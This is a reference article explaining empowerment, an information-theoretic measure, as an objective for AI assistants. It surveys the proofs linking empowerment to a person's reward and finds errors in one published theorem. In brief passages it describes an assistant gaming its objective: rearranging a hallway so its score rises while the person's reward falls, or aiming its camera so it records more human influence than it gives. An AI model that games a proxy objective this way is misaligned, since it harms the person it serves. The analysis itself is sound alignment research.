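# When maximizing a person's empowerment helps or harms that person's goals

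## What does it mean for an assistant to maximize a person's empowerment?

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure of how much a person, an animal or a robot can influence what happens next. It is high when different actions reliably lead to different outcomes, and zero when the agent's actions make no difference. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) introduced it as something an artificial agent could seek for itself. Since about 2016, other researchers have applied it to people, proposing AI assistants that act to raise a user's empowerment without working out what that user wants.

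The proposal responds to a problem with goal inference, the more usual design, in which the assistant estimates the person's goal from their behaviour and then helps with it. The best-known formal version is the assistance game, in which human and machine work for the same goals but only the human knows them. Heitzig and Potham (2026) note in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that this assumes the person has a true utility function that interaction can identify. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) observe in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that people act badly by their own standards, change their preferences, and sometimes do not know their goals, which makes such a function hard to identify.

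A wrong guess about a person's goal can leave them worse off than no help at all. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, simulated a person trapped by heavy blocks that only a robot can move. A robot that is mistaken or unsure about the goal sometimes puts a block on the square the person is trying to reach. The person then waits beside the block, which gives the robot no new evidence about the goal, so it never corrects itself and both stay stuck. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, describe a milder case in which a user accepts a long piece of code from a coding assistant, then has to spend time fixing the part based on a wrong assumption.

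Du and colleagues suggest a different division of labour. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot could pick the person up and carry them to their predicted destination, or it could move the objects and let the person walk, which doesn't require knowing where they are going.

### The vocabulary of goals and choices

Researchers usually model assistance as a series of steps. At each step the world is in some *state*, such as the positions of the person, the robot and every block. The person and the assistant each take an *action*, and the state changes, perhaps partly by chance. A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, for choosing actions. The *reward* of a state is a number representing how well it serves the person's goals.

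Later rewards normally count for less. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number below 1, and a reward that arrives k steps from now has weight γ to the power k. A reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight when γ is 0.9 and about 90% when γ is 0.99, so a discount factor near 1 means a long horizon.

Models of human behaviour have to allow for the fact that nobody always picks the best action. A *Boltzmann-rational* person chooses better actions more often than worse ones. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the discounted reward the person can expect after taking it and β sets how strongly the person favours better actions. If one action is worth 1 and the only other is worth 0, a person with β = 0 is equally likely to choose either. They choose the better action 73% of the time with β = 1, and more than 99% of the time with β = 5.

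Goal inference typically uses a model of this sort in reverse, to infer a person's goal from their actions. Suppose a robot assigns 50% probability to each of two goals a person might have, reaching door B or reaching door C. The probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence are the *prior over goals*. The person then steps towards C. If someone bound for C would take that step 73% of the time and someone bound for B only 27% of the time, the robot should raise its probability for C from 50% to 73%. More steps sharpen the estimate. But the calculation only divides probability among the goals on the robot's list, so if the true goal is missing, the robot can become steadily more confident in a wrong one. The same can happen if its model of how people choose is wrong.

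### Influence measured in bits

Klyubin and colleagues took their measure from communication theory. A sender transmits a signal through a noisy channel, so what the receiver gets may differ from what was sent. The *mutual information* between the sent and received signals is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Some papers use natural logarithms and measure in nats, each about 1.44 bits. Mutual information depends partly on the channel and partly on how often the sender uses each signal. The *channel capacity* is the largest mutual information the channel permits over every possible way of choosing signals, so it depends only on the channel.

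Now let the signal be a sequence of actions, and let the thing received be what the agent's sensors register n steps later. The world in between is the channel. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

empowerment = maximum, over all ways of choosing the n actions, of I(actions; sensor reading n steps later)

where I stands for mutual information. Work on assistance mostly puts the later state of the world in place of the sensor reading. In the original version the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, use a more generous version in which the person may react to events along the way, and in which the whole path counts as well as its end point.

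For example, suppose a person in a hall must choose one of four doors. If the doors lead to four different rooms, an observer who knows which room the person entered can tell which door they chose, and empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the doors lead to the same room, there are only three possible outcomes, and empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If all four doors jam, the person stays in the hall whichever door they try, and empowerment is 0.

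The middle case also shows why the definition specifies a maximum. Someone who used the four doors equally often would end up in the shared room half the time and in each of the other two a quarter of the time, which gives only 1.5 bits. To reach 1.58 bits, they would have to choose doors so that they ended up in each of the three rooms equally often. In a fourth arrangement, every door opens, but chance decides which room lies behind it. The person can end up in any of the four rooms, but empowerment is again 0 because their choice of door has no effect on which one.

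Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, worked through a larger case. An agent on an open grid can step in four directions or stay put. After five steps it could be in any of 61 cells, which gives it 5.93 bits of empowerment. A fixed box slightly lowers the empowerment of an agent near it, to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push raises it, to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can now control the box's final position as well as its own. The gain disappears if the agent cannot perceive the movable box.

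They wanted a "universal" utility function that a designer would not have to rebuild for every new organism or task, and did not have assistance in mind. They noticed that many specific aims involve having more options. Money gives a person more things to do, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and players of the board game Othello do better on average when they have more legal moves. Their slogan was "everything else being equal, keep your options open". *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) traces the idea back to the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster, whose maxim was always to act so as to increase the number of choices.

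### From the agent's own options to someone else's

Empowerment can be computed for one agent, the person, and used as the objective of another, the assistant. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues trace this idea to 2017, before there were algorithms for it, when Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed replacing Asimov's laws of robotics with three empowerment heuristics, one of which was to keep the human's empowerment high. Du and colleagues then turned the idea into a training method and tested it with real users.

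In an example used to introduce the idea, a robot operates four doors, and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that infers goals mistakes the person's goal for door B and helps with the wrong door. A robot that maximizes empowerment calculates that the person would have the most influence with both B and C open, so it opens C without ever learning that the person wanted it. Opening all four doors would add nothing, because door A is too small for the person and door D leads to the same place as C. If staying put is not counted as an option, the person's empowerment is 0 bits with only B open, 1 bit with B and C open, and still 1 bit with all four open.

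In the drawing, "more options" means more distinguishable places that this particular person can get to, not more doors. The robot still needs to know quite a lot about the person, such as how wide they are, even though it doesn't need to know their goal.

### What a person could do and what they do

Empowerment in the original sense measures potential. It is calculated from the way of choosing actions that attains the maximum, but nobody has to behave that way. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, stress that even an agent driven by empowerment only calculates how it *could* affect the world. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise use the maximizing behaviour to score a state, not to predict what the human will do.

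Myers and colleagues use a different quantity, which they call *effective empowerment*. They drop the maximum and take the mutual information between actions and later states under the policies that the person and the assistant actually follow. For the same actions and horizon, effective empowerment can never exceed empowerment and can be much lower. In the hall with four doors and four rooms, a person who takes one door 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly among the other three has an effective empowerment of about 0.63 bits, compared with an empowerment of 2 bits. If the person always takes the same door, effective empowerment is zero.

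| The hall | Empowerment | Effective empowerment if the person uses all doors equally | Effective empowerment if the person always picks the same door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four doors, four rooms | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
| Four doors, two of them to one room | 1.58 bits | 1.5 bits | 0 |
| Four doors, chance decides the room | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four jammed doors | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The effective version is more practical because an assistant can observe what the person does, but not everything they might do under some cleverer policy. Myers and colleagues also see a benefit in having the assistant increase the person's influence over the states they actually head for, rather than spread its effort equally across all states.

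The drawback is that effective empowerment depends on the person's habits as well as their surroundings. A fall in it may mean that the person has lost options, or only that they have made up their mind. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the example of a person who has one fixed goal and always takes the same action to pursue it. Because the action never varies, it generates no information, even if the person gets exactly what they want. If their goals differ from one occasion to the next, their actions do carry information, all of it about which goal they were pursuing. An assistant also gets no credit for freeing a jammed door that the person has stopped trying, at least until they try it again.

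The literature does not always distinguish empowerment from effective empowerment. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) use "empowerment" to mean effective empowerment. They give the example of two agents locked in separate rooms, one of whom has a key. They say the agent with the key has more effective empowerment even if it chooses not to leave. That is true of empowerment, but their formula for effective empowerment uses the agents' actual behaviour, so a key that its owner never uses adds nothing.

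### Turning the measure into a reward

Either quantity can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, the method in which a system tries actions, receives a number after each, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring in larger totals. Du and colleagues add empowerment to whatever other reward the assistant has:

assistant's reward = original reward + c × (the person's empowerment in the current state)

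The original reward covers things unrelated to the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. The constant c sets the weight of empowerment relative to that reward. For their user study, where the assistant had to learn alongside a human in real time, Du and colleagues replaced the channel capacity with a rougher proxy, the spread of the final states from a few random trial runs.

Myers and colleagues make effective empowerment the assistant's whole objective. At each step, they take the mutual information between the person's current action and the state a random number of steps later. The discount factor γ sets the average number of steps, which is about ten when γ is 0.9. They then sum these amounts over time, discounting later ones by the same factor. Because the sum includes later steps, it rewards preparation. A robot may spend several steps moving a block, with no immediate effect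 on the person's options, if the person will have more exits afterwards. Yang and colleagues use the same kind of discounted sum, but they measure the information between a sequence of actions and the state a fixed number of steps ahead.

Ellis and colleagues extend empowerment to language models, treating a program's text as the state and the programmer's decisions to accept, reject or type as the actions. Routine code is easy to predict, so writing it gives the programmer little influence over the final program. Ellis and colleagues therefore train the assistant to complete predictable code and stop where a language model can't confidently predict what comes next, on the theory that the programmer should make the real decision that begins there.

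None of these formulas includes a term for what the person wants. Du and colleagues hope that a person who can more easily reach many states can more easily reach whichever one they want. There is some support for this. Myers and colleagues prove a theorem that links effective empowerment to reward under certain assumptions, and several groups have run experiments. But a choice of four doors gives a person 2 bits of empowerment whether the doors open onto a pharmacy, a kitchen, a bedroom and a garden or onto four empty cupboards. Klyubin and colleagues recognized this problem from the start, noting that an animal living in total darkness that could make a flash and see it would be more empowered if it kept both its eyes and its flash, whether or not flashing was of any use to it. The problem matters more for an assistant, because the person it serves usually wants something in particular.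 When does having more influence over the future, regardless of what that future holds, make the person more likely to get what they want?

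## What has been proved about empowerment and the person's reward?

The main guarantee is Theorem 3.1 of *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which states a lower bound on a person's average reward that rises with their effective empowerment. Myers and colleagues believe it was the first formal link between empowerment and reward. Ellis and colleagues cite the paper when they call empowerment a proxy for the human's reward function. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, adapt the theorem to argue that effective empowerment can measure how capable an AI agent is. Even if the bound were correct, it would guarantee less than the word "proxy" suggests, and small examples expose gaps in the proof.

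### A floor under the average

The theorem treats the person's reward function as a random draw from a prior over goals. The prior can describe what one person might want, the different tasks they may take on, or a population of people with different aims. J is the discounted reward the person obtains, averaged over these draws and over starting states, and Myers and colleagues scale it to lie between 0 and 1. E is effective empowerment, summed over time as in the assistant's objective and measured in nats. For a Boltzmann-rational person with any β above 0, and for γ close enough to 1, the claim is

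√E ≤ (β/e) × J

where e is about 2.718. Turned round, it becomes a minimum for the reward:

J ≥ (e/β) × √E

| β | Floor on J when E = 0.05 nats | Floor on J when E = 0.1 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The guaranteed minimum reward is lower for a more rational person. Someone with a high β chooses decisively even when little is at stake, so their actions can carry a lot of information while earning little reward.

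The top row is odd, because J cannot exceed 1. If the theorem is right, a person with β = 0.5 cannot have more than about 0.034 nats of effective empowerment when γ is close enough to 1. That is somewhat suspicious, because someone who picks doors almost at random still decides which room they enter.

Even if the floor is sound, an assistant can raise E and leave the person worse off. Take a person with β = 2 and an assistant that can either leave a hallway alone or rearrange it. If it leaves the hallway alone, E is 0.05, the floor is 0.30 and J is 0.8. If it rearranges the hallway, E is 0.1, the floor is 0.43 and J is 0.5. The person's reward is above the floor in both cases. The assistant rearranges the hallway because doing so doubles its objective, and the person loses three-eighths of their reward. Ruling this out would require proving a ceiling on J that lies close to the floor, and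 the theorem doesn't come with one.

J is also an average over goals. A value of 0.5 can mean that half of the possible goals are fully achievable and the other half are hopeless. A designer thinking about a population might accept that, but an individual user's goal may be in the hopeless half. Myers and colleagues themselves warn that the objective can conflict with a goal such as having children, which narrows a family's later options.

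### What the theorem assumes

The prior over goals has to be uniform over all the ways of dividing a fixed total of reward among the states. Myers and colleagues then rescale the shares and shift them so that their average is zero. No state is more likely than another to matter, even if one is a hospital's pharmacy and the other is its broom cupboard.

This prior also spreads most people's reward over many states. With 100 states, the state with the most reward has about 5% of the total on average. The prior gives probability zero to goals in which the person wants to reach one particular state and is indifferent between all the others, yet reaching one state is the standard task in simulations of assistance.

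The prior also depends on how the designer divides the environment into states. Suppose a building has two rooms, each counted as one state, so the value of being in each room varies by the same amount from one draw to the next. Now suppose the designer counts the second room as two states, and the person splits their time there equally between them. Although the building has not changed, the standard deviation of the first room's value is now twice that of the second's.

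Myers and colleagues note that other priors would also work, but the assistant would then need a correction term favouring the states that are more likely to matter, which they do not derive. Such a term would require some of the knowledge about people's goals that empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

The paper also assumes that the person can get to any state given unlimited time. This fails whenever a choice is permanent, such as selling a house to a buyer who will never sell it back. The condition as printed is weaker, requiring only that each state have some chance of following from the starting state. A world in which the person picks one of two rooms and the door locks behind them forever can meet it. But the proof needs the stronger version, because it relies on early actions having no lasting effect.

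The person must also be Boltzmann-rational, which allows random mistakes but not systematic ones. For example, if the labels on two doors are swapped, a person who trusts the labels will always enter the wrong room. If their goal is equally likely to be either room, their choice of door carries a full bit of information about where they end up, yet their reward is the lowest possible. Ordinary misunderstandings have a milder version of the same effect. The person must also understand the assistant, because the value of an action depends on what the assistant will do next. Myers and colleagues suggest viewing the assistant's task as a search for a Nash equilibrium, in which each party responds as well as it can to the other. A new user doesn't yet know an unfamiliar robot well enough to do this.

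The theorem requires a long horizon, meaning a "sufficiently large" γ, but gives no threshold, and the necessary value could depend on β and on the environment. Myers and colleagues used a standard γ of 0.9 in their experiments, which gives a horizon of about ten steps. Ellis and colleagues analyse their coding assistant with γ set to 0, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

Finally, the theorem concerns one person and one assistant who have the same view of the world. J does not account for anyone else, and Yang and colleagues prove a separate result about how much empowerment a bystander can lose. The shared view matters because the assistant measures influence through what it observes. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might exploit the objective. For instance, a robot that pointed its camera only at the objects a person was moving could record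 more human influence without giving the person any more.

### How the proof works

The proof uses three lemmas to connect the person's actions to their success through their reward function. If the actions carry information about the distant future, they must carry at least as much about what the person wants. And if they carry a lot of information about what the person wants, the person must be doing well.

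Lemma B.1 deals with the future. It rests on the data processing inequality, a basic result about information passing along a chain. If Alice tells Bob something and Bob tells Carol, and Carol has no other source, Carol cannot know more about Alice's message than Bob does. Myers and colleagues put the person's actions at one end of such a chain, the distant future at the other, and the reward function in the middle. They conclude that, as γ approaches 1,

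information between actions and the future state ≤ information between actions and the reward function

Lemma B.2 bounds how predictable a Boltzmann-rational person's choice can be. *Entropy* measures uncertainty, and for k equally likely actions it is ln k nats. If the person chooses among k actions, each worth between 0 and 1, the entropy of the choice is at least ln k − (β/e)².

Lemma B.3 brings in the reward. The information between an action and the reward function is the drop in uncertainty about the action once the reward function is known, and Lemma B.2 limits that drop. Myers and colleagues then multiply β/e by the expected reward Q:

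information between actions and the reward function ≤ ((β/e) × Q)²

Putting the inequalities together gives E ≤ ((β/e) × J)², and taking the square root gives the theorem.

The third and latest version of *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, from January 2025, has the same theorem and proof as the conference text. Myers and colleagues answered "yes" on a checklist the conference asked for when asked whether every theoretical result had a complete and correct proof.

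### Testing Lemma B.3

The checks from here on are this reference's own calculations rather than published results, and a reader can repeat them by hand.

Lemma B.2 is correct. It bounds the information by (β/e)², about 0.135β², and the information never exceeds β²/8, or 0.125β². The problem is in Lemma B.3, which multiplies the bound by Q. Since Q is at most 1, this makes the bound tighter, and Lemma B.2 doesn't justify the tighter bound.

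A person chooses once between two rooms, one worth 1 to them and the other worth 0, and each room is equally likely to be the one they want. With β = 1, they pick the room they want 73.1% of the time. The uncertainty about their choice is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, before anyone knows which room they want, and 0.582 nats once that is known. The choice therefore carries 0.111 nats of information about the reward function.

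The expected reward is 0.731, so the limit in Lemma B.3 is (0.731/2.718)², or 0.072 nats. The true value is about 1.5 times that. An intermediate line of the proof uses the person's gain over a random choice, 0.731 − 0.5 = 0.231, which gives a limit of 0.007 nats, even further from the true value.

The example has only two possible reward functions, whereas the theorem assumes a uniform prior, but the proof of Lemma B.3 never uses that prior. Switching the example to a uniform prior doesn't help anyway. If the two rooms' values are uniform shares shifted to average zero, as the paper describes, the choice carries about 0.039 nats of information and the limit is about 0.0009.

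The error seems to come from confusing the gap in value between the best and worst actions with the person's average gain from choosing well. If the gap is only 0.5, the person has less reason to prefer one action over the other, and Lemma B.2 gives a tighter limit, with β/2 in place of β. In the example, however, the gap is 1 and the average gain is 0.231, because the person often errs and even a random choice succeeds half the time.

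The same lemma contains a smaller error. For a sequence of K actions with A possibilities at each step, the proof gives the maximum entropy as ln(K × A), but it should be K × ln A. For ten choices among four doors, the correct maximum is 13.9 nats, and the printed formula gives 3.7.

A 2025 blog post that works through the proof also objects to multiplying by a number below 1 and questions the order of the chain in Lemma B.1. The post concludes that the theorem still holds when the person earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and the assistant leaves that goal within reach. The choice between two rooms meets these conditions, but Lemma B.3 fails there.

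A theorem can be true even if a lemma in its proof fails, because another argument might prove it, so it has to be tested separately.

### Testing the theorem

Take a world with two rooms in which the person's action at every step determines which room they are in next. Each room is always reachable from the other. The person's goal gives a share D of the reward to the first room and 1 − D to the second, with D equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The reward for a step in the first room is (1 − γ)(D − ½), and for the second room D is replaced by 1 − D. These are the zero-mean rewards that the paper describes. (The printed formula places the brackets differently and would subtract ½ at every step, which would drive J far below zero and make the theorem fail at once.)

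The factor (1 − γ) keeps the total reward from growing as the horizon lengthens, but it also makes the reward from any single step very small when γ is near 1. Each choice of room affects only one step's reward, because the person can change rooms again at the next step. With γ = 0.99 and β = 2, even a person who cares about only one of the rooms picks it just 50.5% of the time, which is close to chance.

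Their average reward is therefore close to zero. The advantage of the preferred room and the person's tendency to choose it are both proportional to (1 − γ), so the expected reward per step is about β(1 − γ)²/12. There are effectively 1/(1 − γ) steps in the discounted sum, which gives

J ≈ β(1 − γ)/12

Effective empowerment falls more slowly once the square root is taken. With probability 1 − γ, the later state in its formula is the very next one, and the action determines it completely. Otherwise it depends on later choices, which are nearly random. The information per step comes to about (1 − γ)²/2, and the sum over time is

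E ≈ (1 − γ)/2

| With β = 2 | √E | (β/e) × J |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 | 0.071 | 0.0012 |
| γ = 0.999 | 0.022 | 0.00012 |

Under the theorem, the middle column should never be larger than the right-hand one. At γ = 0.99 it is nearly 60 times larger, and at γ = 0.999 about 180 times. For any fixed β, the inequality fails when γ is close enough to 1, which is where the theorem is supposed to apply.

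The cause is the chain in Lemma B.1, in which actions can affect the future only through the reward function. But actions also affect the future directly, since a person who walks into a room is then in that room, whatever their reasons for going. In the two-room world with β = 2, an action carries about three times as much information about the later state as about the reward function. With β = 0, it would carry no information about the reward function, but the person would still control where they went next.

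Lemma B.1 concerns the limit as γ goes to 1. In this world both sides of its inequality go to zero, so the lemma holds trivially. But the theorem needs the inequality to hold before the limit, where the side that should be smaller is larger.

Under a different reading of the definitions, the theorem's inequality holds in the two-room world, but because of reward that everyone gets, including people with no influence. The appendix states that J lies between 0 and 1, which suggests that rewards are never negative. If the reward for a step is (1 − γ) times the room's share, J is about 0.5 and the inequality holds by a wide margin. But a person permanently locked in one room also averages 0.5, because the two rooms are worth the same when averaged over all possible goals.

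The theorem can also fail when rewards are non-negative. Suppose a person starts in a hall, chooses one of two rooms, and can never leave it. As γ approaches 1, E approaches ln 2, so √E approaches about 0.83. If the rewards for the hall and the two rooms are uniformly random shares of a total of 1, even a person who always chooses the better room averages only 0.5. The inequality therefore fails for every β below about 4.5. This world meets the reachability condition as printed, but not as the paper describes it in words.

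The remaining possibility is that J includes a bonus for acting unpredictably. Myers and colleagues once call the human objective "MaxEnt", a name for objectives with such a bonus, but their formulas for J don't include one. Song and colleagues do include it. At each step, their J gains 1/β times the negative logarithm of the chosen action's probability. In the two-room world with γ = 0.99 and β = 2, this bonus adds up to about 35, while the actual reward is less than 0.002. The inequality then holds easily, but almost all of its right-hand side comes from the bonus, so a high value of this J is not evidence that the person got what they wanted.

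Song and colleagues refer to Myers and colleagues for the detailed proofs and repeat the chain with the reward in the middle, so their version has the same problem. Their main text omits the bonus and describes the result as a lower bound on mean discounted reward. But they treat the link between empowerment and performance as a hypothesis and test it on AI agents. They find a strong correlation overall, though empowerment does not reliably rank the agents. On the Reddit tasks in WebArena, a benchmark for web browsing, OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of tasks and GPT-4o completed 14%, yet o3's estimated effective empowerment was 0.39 bits and GPT-4o's was 0.71. GPT-4o does score higher than o3 when the score is discounted for the number of steps taken.

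### What can be proved

Part of the argument survives in a corrected form. For a single choice by a Boltzmann-rational person,

information between the action and the reward function ≤ β × (the person's gain over acting at random)

This holds for any prior and any scale of reward. It follows because the logarithm of an action's probability under the Boltzmann formula is βQ minus a constant, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. In the swapped-rooms example with β = 1, the information is 0.111 nats and the limit is 0.231 nats.

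The limit concerns what an observer could learn about the person's goal. To get from there to effective empowerment, one has to account for the random part of the person's behaviour, which Lemma B.1 leaves out. An action cannot carry more information about the future than its own entropy. That entropy consists of the information about the reward function plus whatever randomness remains once the reward function is known. So, for a single step,

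gain over acting at random ≥ (effective empowerment − remaining randomness) / β

In the single choice between two rooms, the action determines the outcome and effective empowerment is 0.693 nats. With β = 1, the remaining randomness is 0.582 nats, so the gain must be at least 0.111, and the real gain is 0.231. With β = 5, the remaining randomness is only 0.040 nats, the minimum gain is 0.131, and the real gain is 0.493. With β = 0, the minimum is zero, as it should be for someone who chooses at random. The corrected minimum avoids the absurd values in the top row of the earlier table, but it is well below the real gain when β is 1 or 5, and an assistant can't calculate it without knowing how much of the person's behaviour is noise.

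It also gives a lower bound on the wrong quantity, the person's gain over acting at random. That gain can rise because their choices get better or because their mistakes get worse. Suppose a person with β = 2 chooses between two rooms, one worth 1 to them and the other worth 0.8. On average they get 0.92, compared with 0.90 if they chose at random. An assistant then spoils whichever room the person doesn't want, so that it is worth 0. The person takes more care and picks correctly 88% of the time. Their gain over a random choice rises from 0.02 to 0.38, but their reward falls from 0.92 to 0.88.

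*The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) proves, without relying on noisy choosers, that empowerment sets a lower bound on "zero-shot adaptation", which is how well an agent with a fixed repertoire of skills does when given a new reward function and no further training. The rewards are drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution centred on zero, so an agent that does the same thing regardless of the reward earns nothing on average. Adaptation depends on how much the distribution of future states can differ between the agent's skills.

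In an example with two states, each state's reward has a variance of 2 under the paper's scaling. If one skill leads reliably to each state, an agent that picks the better skill earns 0.80 on average. If each skill reaches its intended state only 75% of the time, the average falls to 0.40, and if both skills lead to the same mixture of states, it is zero. The variance is set so that splitting a state into smaller ones doesn't change the distribution of returns, which means the result doesn't depend on how the designer divides the world into states. The result requires the agent to know the reward function and select the right skill for it, which a confused or careless person may not do.

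Perfect choice is likewise a condition in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, where Proposition 3 relates the original kind of empowerment, the channel capacity, to a person's ability to reach goals. It covers a single decision with k possible outcomes, each of which might be the goal. For each outcome, take the best chance the person has of bringing it about, then add up these chances. In the simplest case, the proposition is

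empowerment in bits ≤ log₂ (sum of the best chances)

A more general version subtracts a penalty from empowerment when actions have unpredictable results. If all k outcomes are equally likely to be the goal, the sum divided by k is the average probability of success for someone who always chooses the best action. The proposition can therefore be rearranged as a floor:

average probability of success ≥ 2^(empowerment) / k

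With four doors that each lead to a different one of four rooms, empowerment is 2 bits and the floor is 100%, which equals the true figure. If each door instead leads to one of the four rooms at random, empowerment is 0 bits and the floor is 25%, which is also the true figure. Between these extremes, the floor can be lower than the true figure. With two rooms and doors that lead to the intended one 75% of the time, empowerment is 0.19 bits and the floor is 57%, compared with a true figure of 75%.

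Heitzig and Potham point out that the inequality stops holding as the person becomes less rational, because their measure of goal attainment depends on the person's mistakes and channel capacity doesn't. For example, a person who chooses at random among four working doors has 2 bits of empowerment but a 25% chance of reaching the right room.

Other guarantees use average attainable value, which also assumes that the person acts optimally but doesn't rely on a measure of information. Maximizing such a measure can leave the person worse off, even if they choose perfectly and all goals are equally likely. Suppose an assistant can set up a hall with four rooms in one of two ways. It can make two rooms perfectly accessible and close off the other two, which gives the person 1 bit of empowerment and a 50% chance of being able to reach the room they want. Or it can give them four unreliable doors,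 each leading to the intended room 55% of the time and to each of the others 15% of the time. The person then gets to the right room 55% of the time but has only 0.29 bits of empowerment, so an assistant that maximizes empowerment closes off two rooms instead.

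## When are options a good stand-in for unknown goals?

Options are valuable mainly when it is unclear which goal will matter. A person who might want either fish or steak tonight has a reason to prefer a restaurant that serves both, even though they will eat only one, while someone certain to want fish gains nothing from the extra choice. An assistant that doesn't know a person's goal is in a similar position, except that it is choosing which options someone else will have.

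Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, gave this idea a precise form. He studied people who first choose a menu and later choose one item from it. On the usual view a menu is worth as much as its best item, so combining two menus can't produce anything better than the better of the two. Kreps considered people for whom the combined menu may be strictly better than either, and for whom a menu is always at least as good as any part of it. He showed that such people can be described as if they were uncertain about their future tastes:

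value of a menu = sum, over possible future tastes, of (probability of the taste × value of the menu's best item under that taste)

If the person is equally likely to want fish or steak, and the right dish is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, then a menu with only one of the dishes is worth 0.5 and a menu with both is worth 1. Under this formula, a new dish adds value only if the person might prefer it to everything already on the menu.

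The probabilities in Kreps's formula are the chooser's own, and an assistant can't easily recover them. *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (Sadowski, 2009) points out that representations of this kind cannot separate beliefs from tastes. Someone who pays extra to keep steak on the menu may expect to want it, or may think they probably won't but would enjoy it enormously if they did. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) shows that a richer set of choices does reveal which future tastes the person considers possible. Its model also allows for people who sometimes prefer a shorter menu, as a dieter might.

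### Averaging over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, apply much the same calculation to a world of states and actions. They were asking whether AI agents would seek power, but their measure can equally score a person's position. For each reward function R the person might have, V*(s) is the most discounted reward they could obtain starting from state s. Averaging this over a prior over goals gives the average attainable value of the state. Turner and colleagues then make two adjustments and call the result POWER:

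POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s), the reward of the current state, because the person is already there and can't change that. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each room's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. A person who must stay in one room has a POWER of 1/2. A person who can choose which of two rooms to stay in has a POWER of 2/3, and with three rooms it is 3/4. This is Kreps's formula with rooms in place of dishes and reward functions in place of tastes.

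An assistant that maximizes average attainable value helps the person on average if the person acts optimally and the assumed prior over goals is right. This is because average attainable value is defined as the average reward of an optimally acting person whose goal is drawn from that prior. Subtracting R(s) can change this result slightly, but not if every state has the same average reward under the prior. In the earlier example, this assistant would choose the four unreliable doors over the two perfect ones.

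Empowerment favours the two perfect doors because it measures only how well the person's actions can be distinguished by their results, without reference to any goals. Its penalty on chance has some justification, since Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* finds that even randomly selected desires favour choices that leave less to chance. But the right size for that penalty depends on what the person stands to gain, which empowerment doesn't measure.

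Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment looks at the state after a fixed number of steps, which can miss control over what happens on the way. Suppose a person spends the afternoon in one of two rooms and the evening in one of two others. In one building the afternoon room determines the evening room, and in another the person chooses each freely. Empowerment is 1 bit in both buildings, whether it is measured for the afternoon or the evening. But with rewards between 0 and 1 as before, someone who chooses well averages a total of 1.33 when the choices are free and 1.23 when the first determines the second. Turner and colleagues accept that a version of empowerment covering whole paths might fix this.

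### A choice between two doors

Suppose an assistant can open either door X, which leads to three rooms, or door Y, which leads to one, but not both. The person wants to reach a particular one of the four rooms and can find their way once a door is open. Opening X gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits of empowerment, and opening Y gives them 0. An assistant that maximizes empowerment will therefore open X whichever room the person wants.

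Let p be the probability that the person wants the room behind Y. Opening X succeeds with probability 1 − p, and opening Y succeeds with probability p.

| p | Chance of success with X open | Chance of success with Y open |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If all four rooms are equally likely to be the goal, p is 0.25 and an assistant that maximizes empowerment picks the better door. When the result of each action is certain, more empowerment means more reachable rooms, and therefore a higher chance of success under a uniform prior. In a single choice of this kind, the assistant behaves exactly as if it believed that every room was equally likely to be wanted.

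Ellis and colleagues argue that empowerment leads to broadly useful actions that help the most people, without any assumption about their goals. Acting on this belief does harm when p is above 0.5. For example, if nine people in ten want the room behind Y, opening X helps only one in ten.

The stakes can change how high p must be for Y to be the better choice. If getting into Y's room is worth 10 to a person who needs it, and getting into the right room behind X is worth 1, Y is better whenever p is above 1/11. At p = 0.25, opening Y is worth 2.5 on average and opening X is worth 0.75.

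If the assistant could open both doors, it would need no prior. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves a general version of this for agents that maximize expected utility. If one position offers every option that another does, plus others, it is never worse, whatever the agent wants. He adds that real choices are rarely like this, because most actions rule out some option that another action would have left open.

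### What the assistant learns

The case for X weakens as the assistant learns more about the goal, and a little evidence may be enough to change which door it should open. Suppose p starts at 0.25, and a person steps towards the door they need 73% of the time and towards the other door 27% of the time. One step towards Y raises p to about 0.47, so the assistant should still open X. A second step towards Y raises p to about 0.71, so the assistant should open Y instead. If it waits for two steps and opens Y only when both are towards Y, it succeeds about 83% of the time, compared with 75% if it always opens X.

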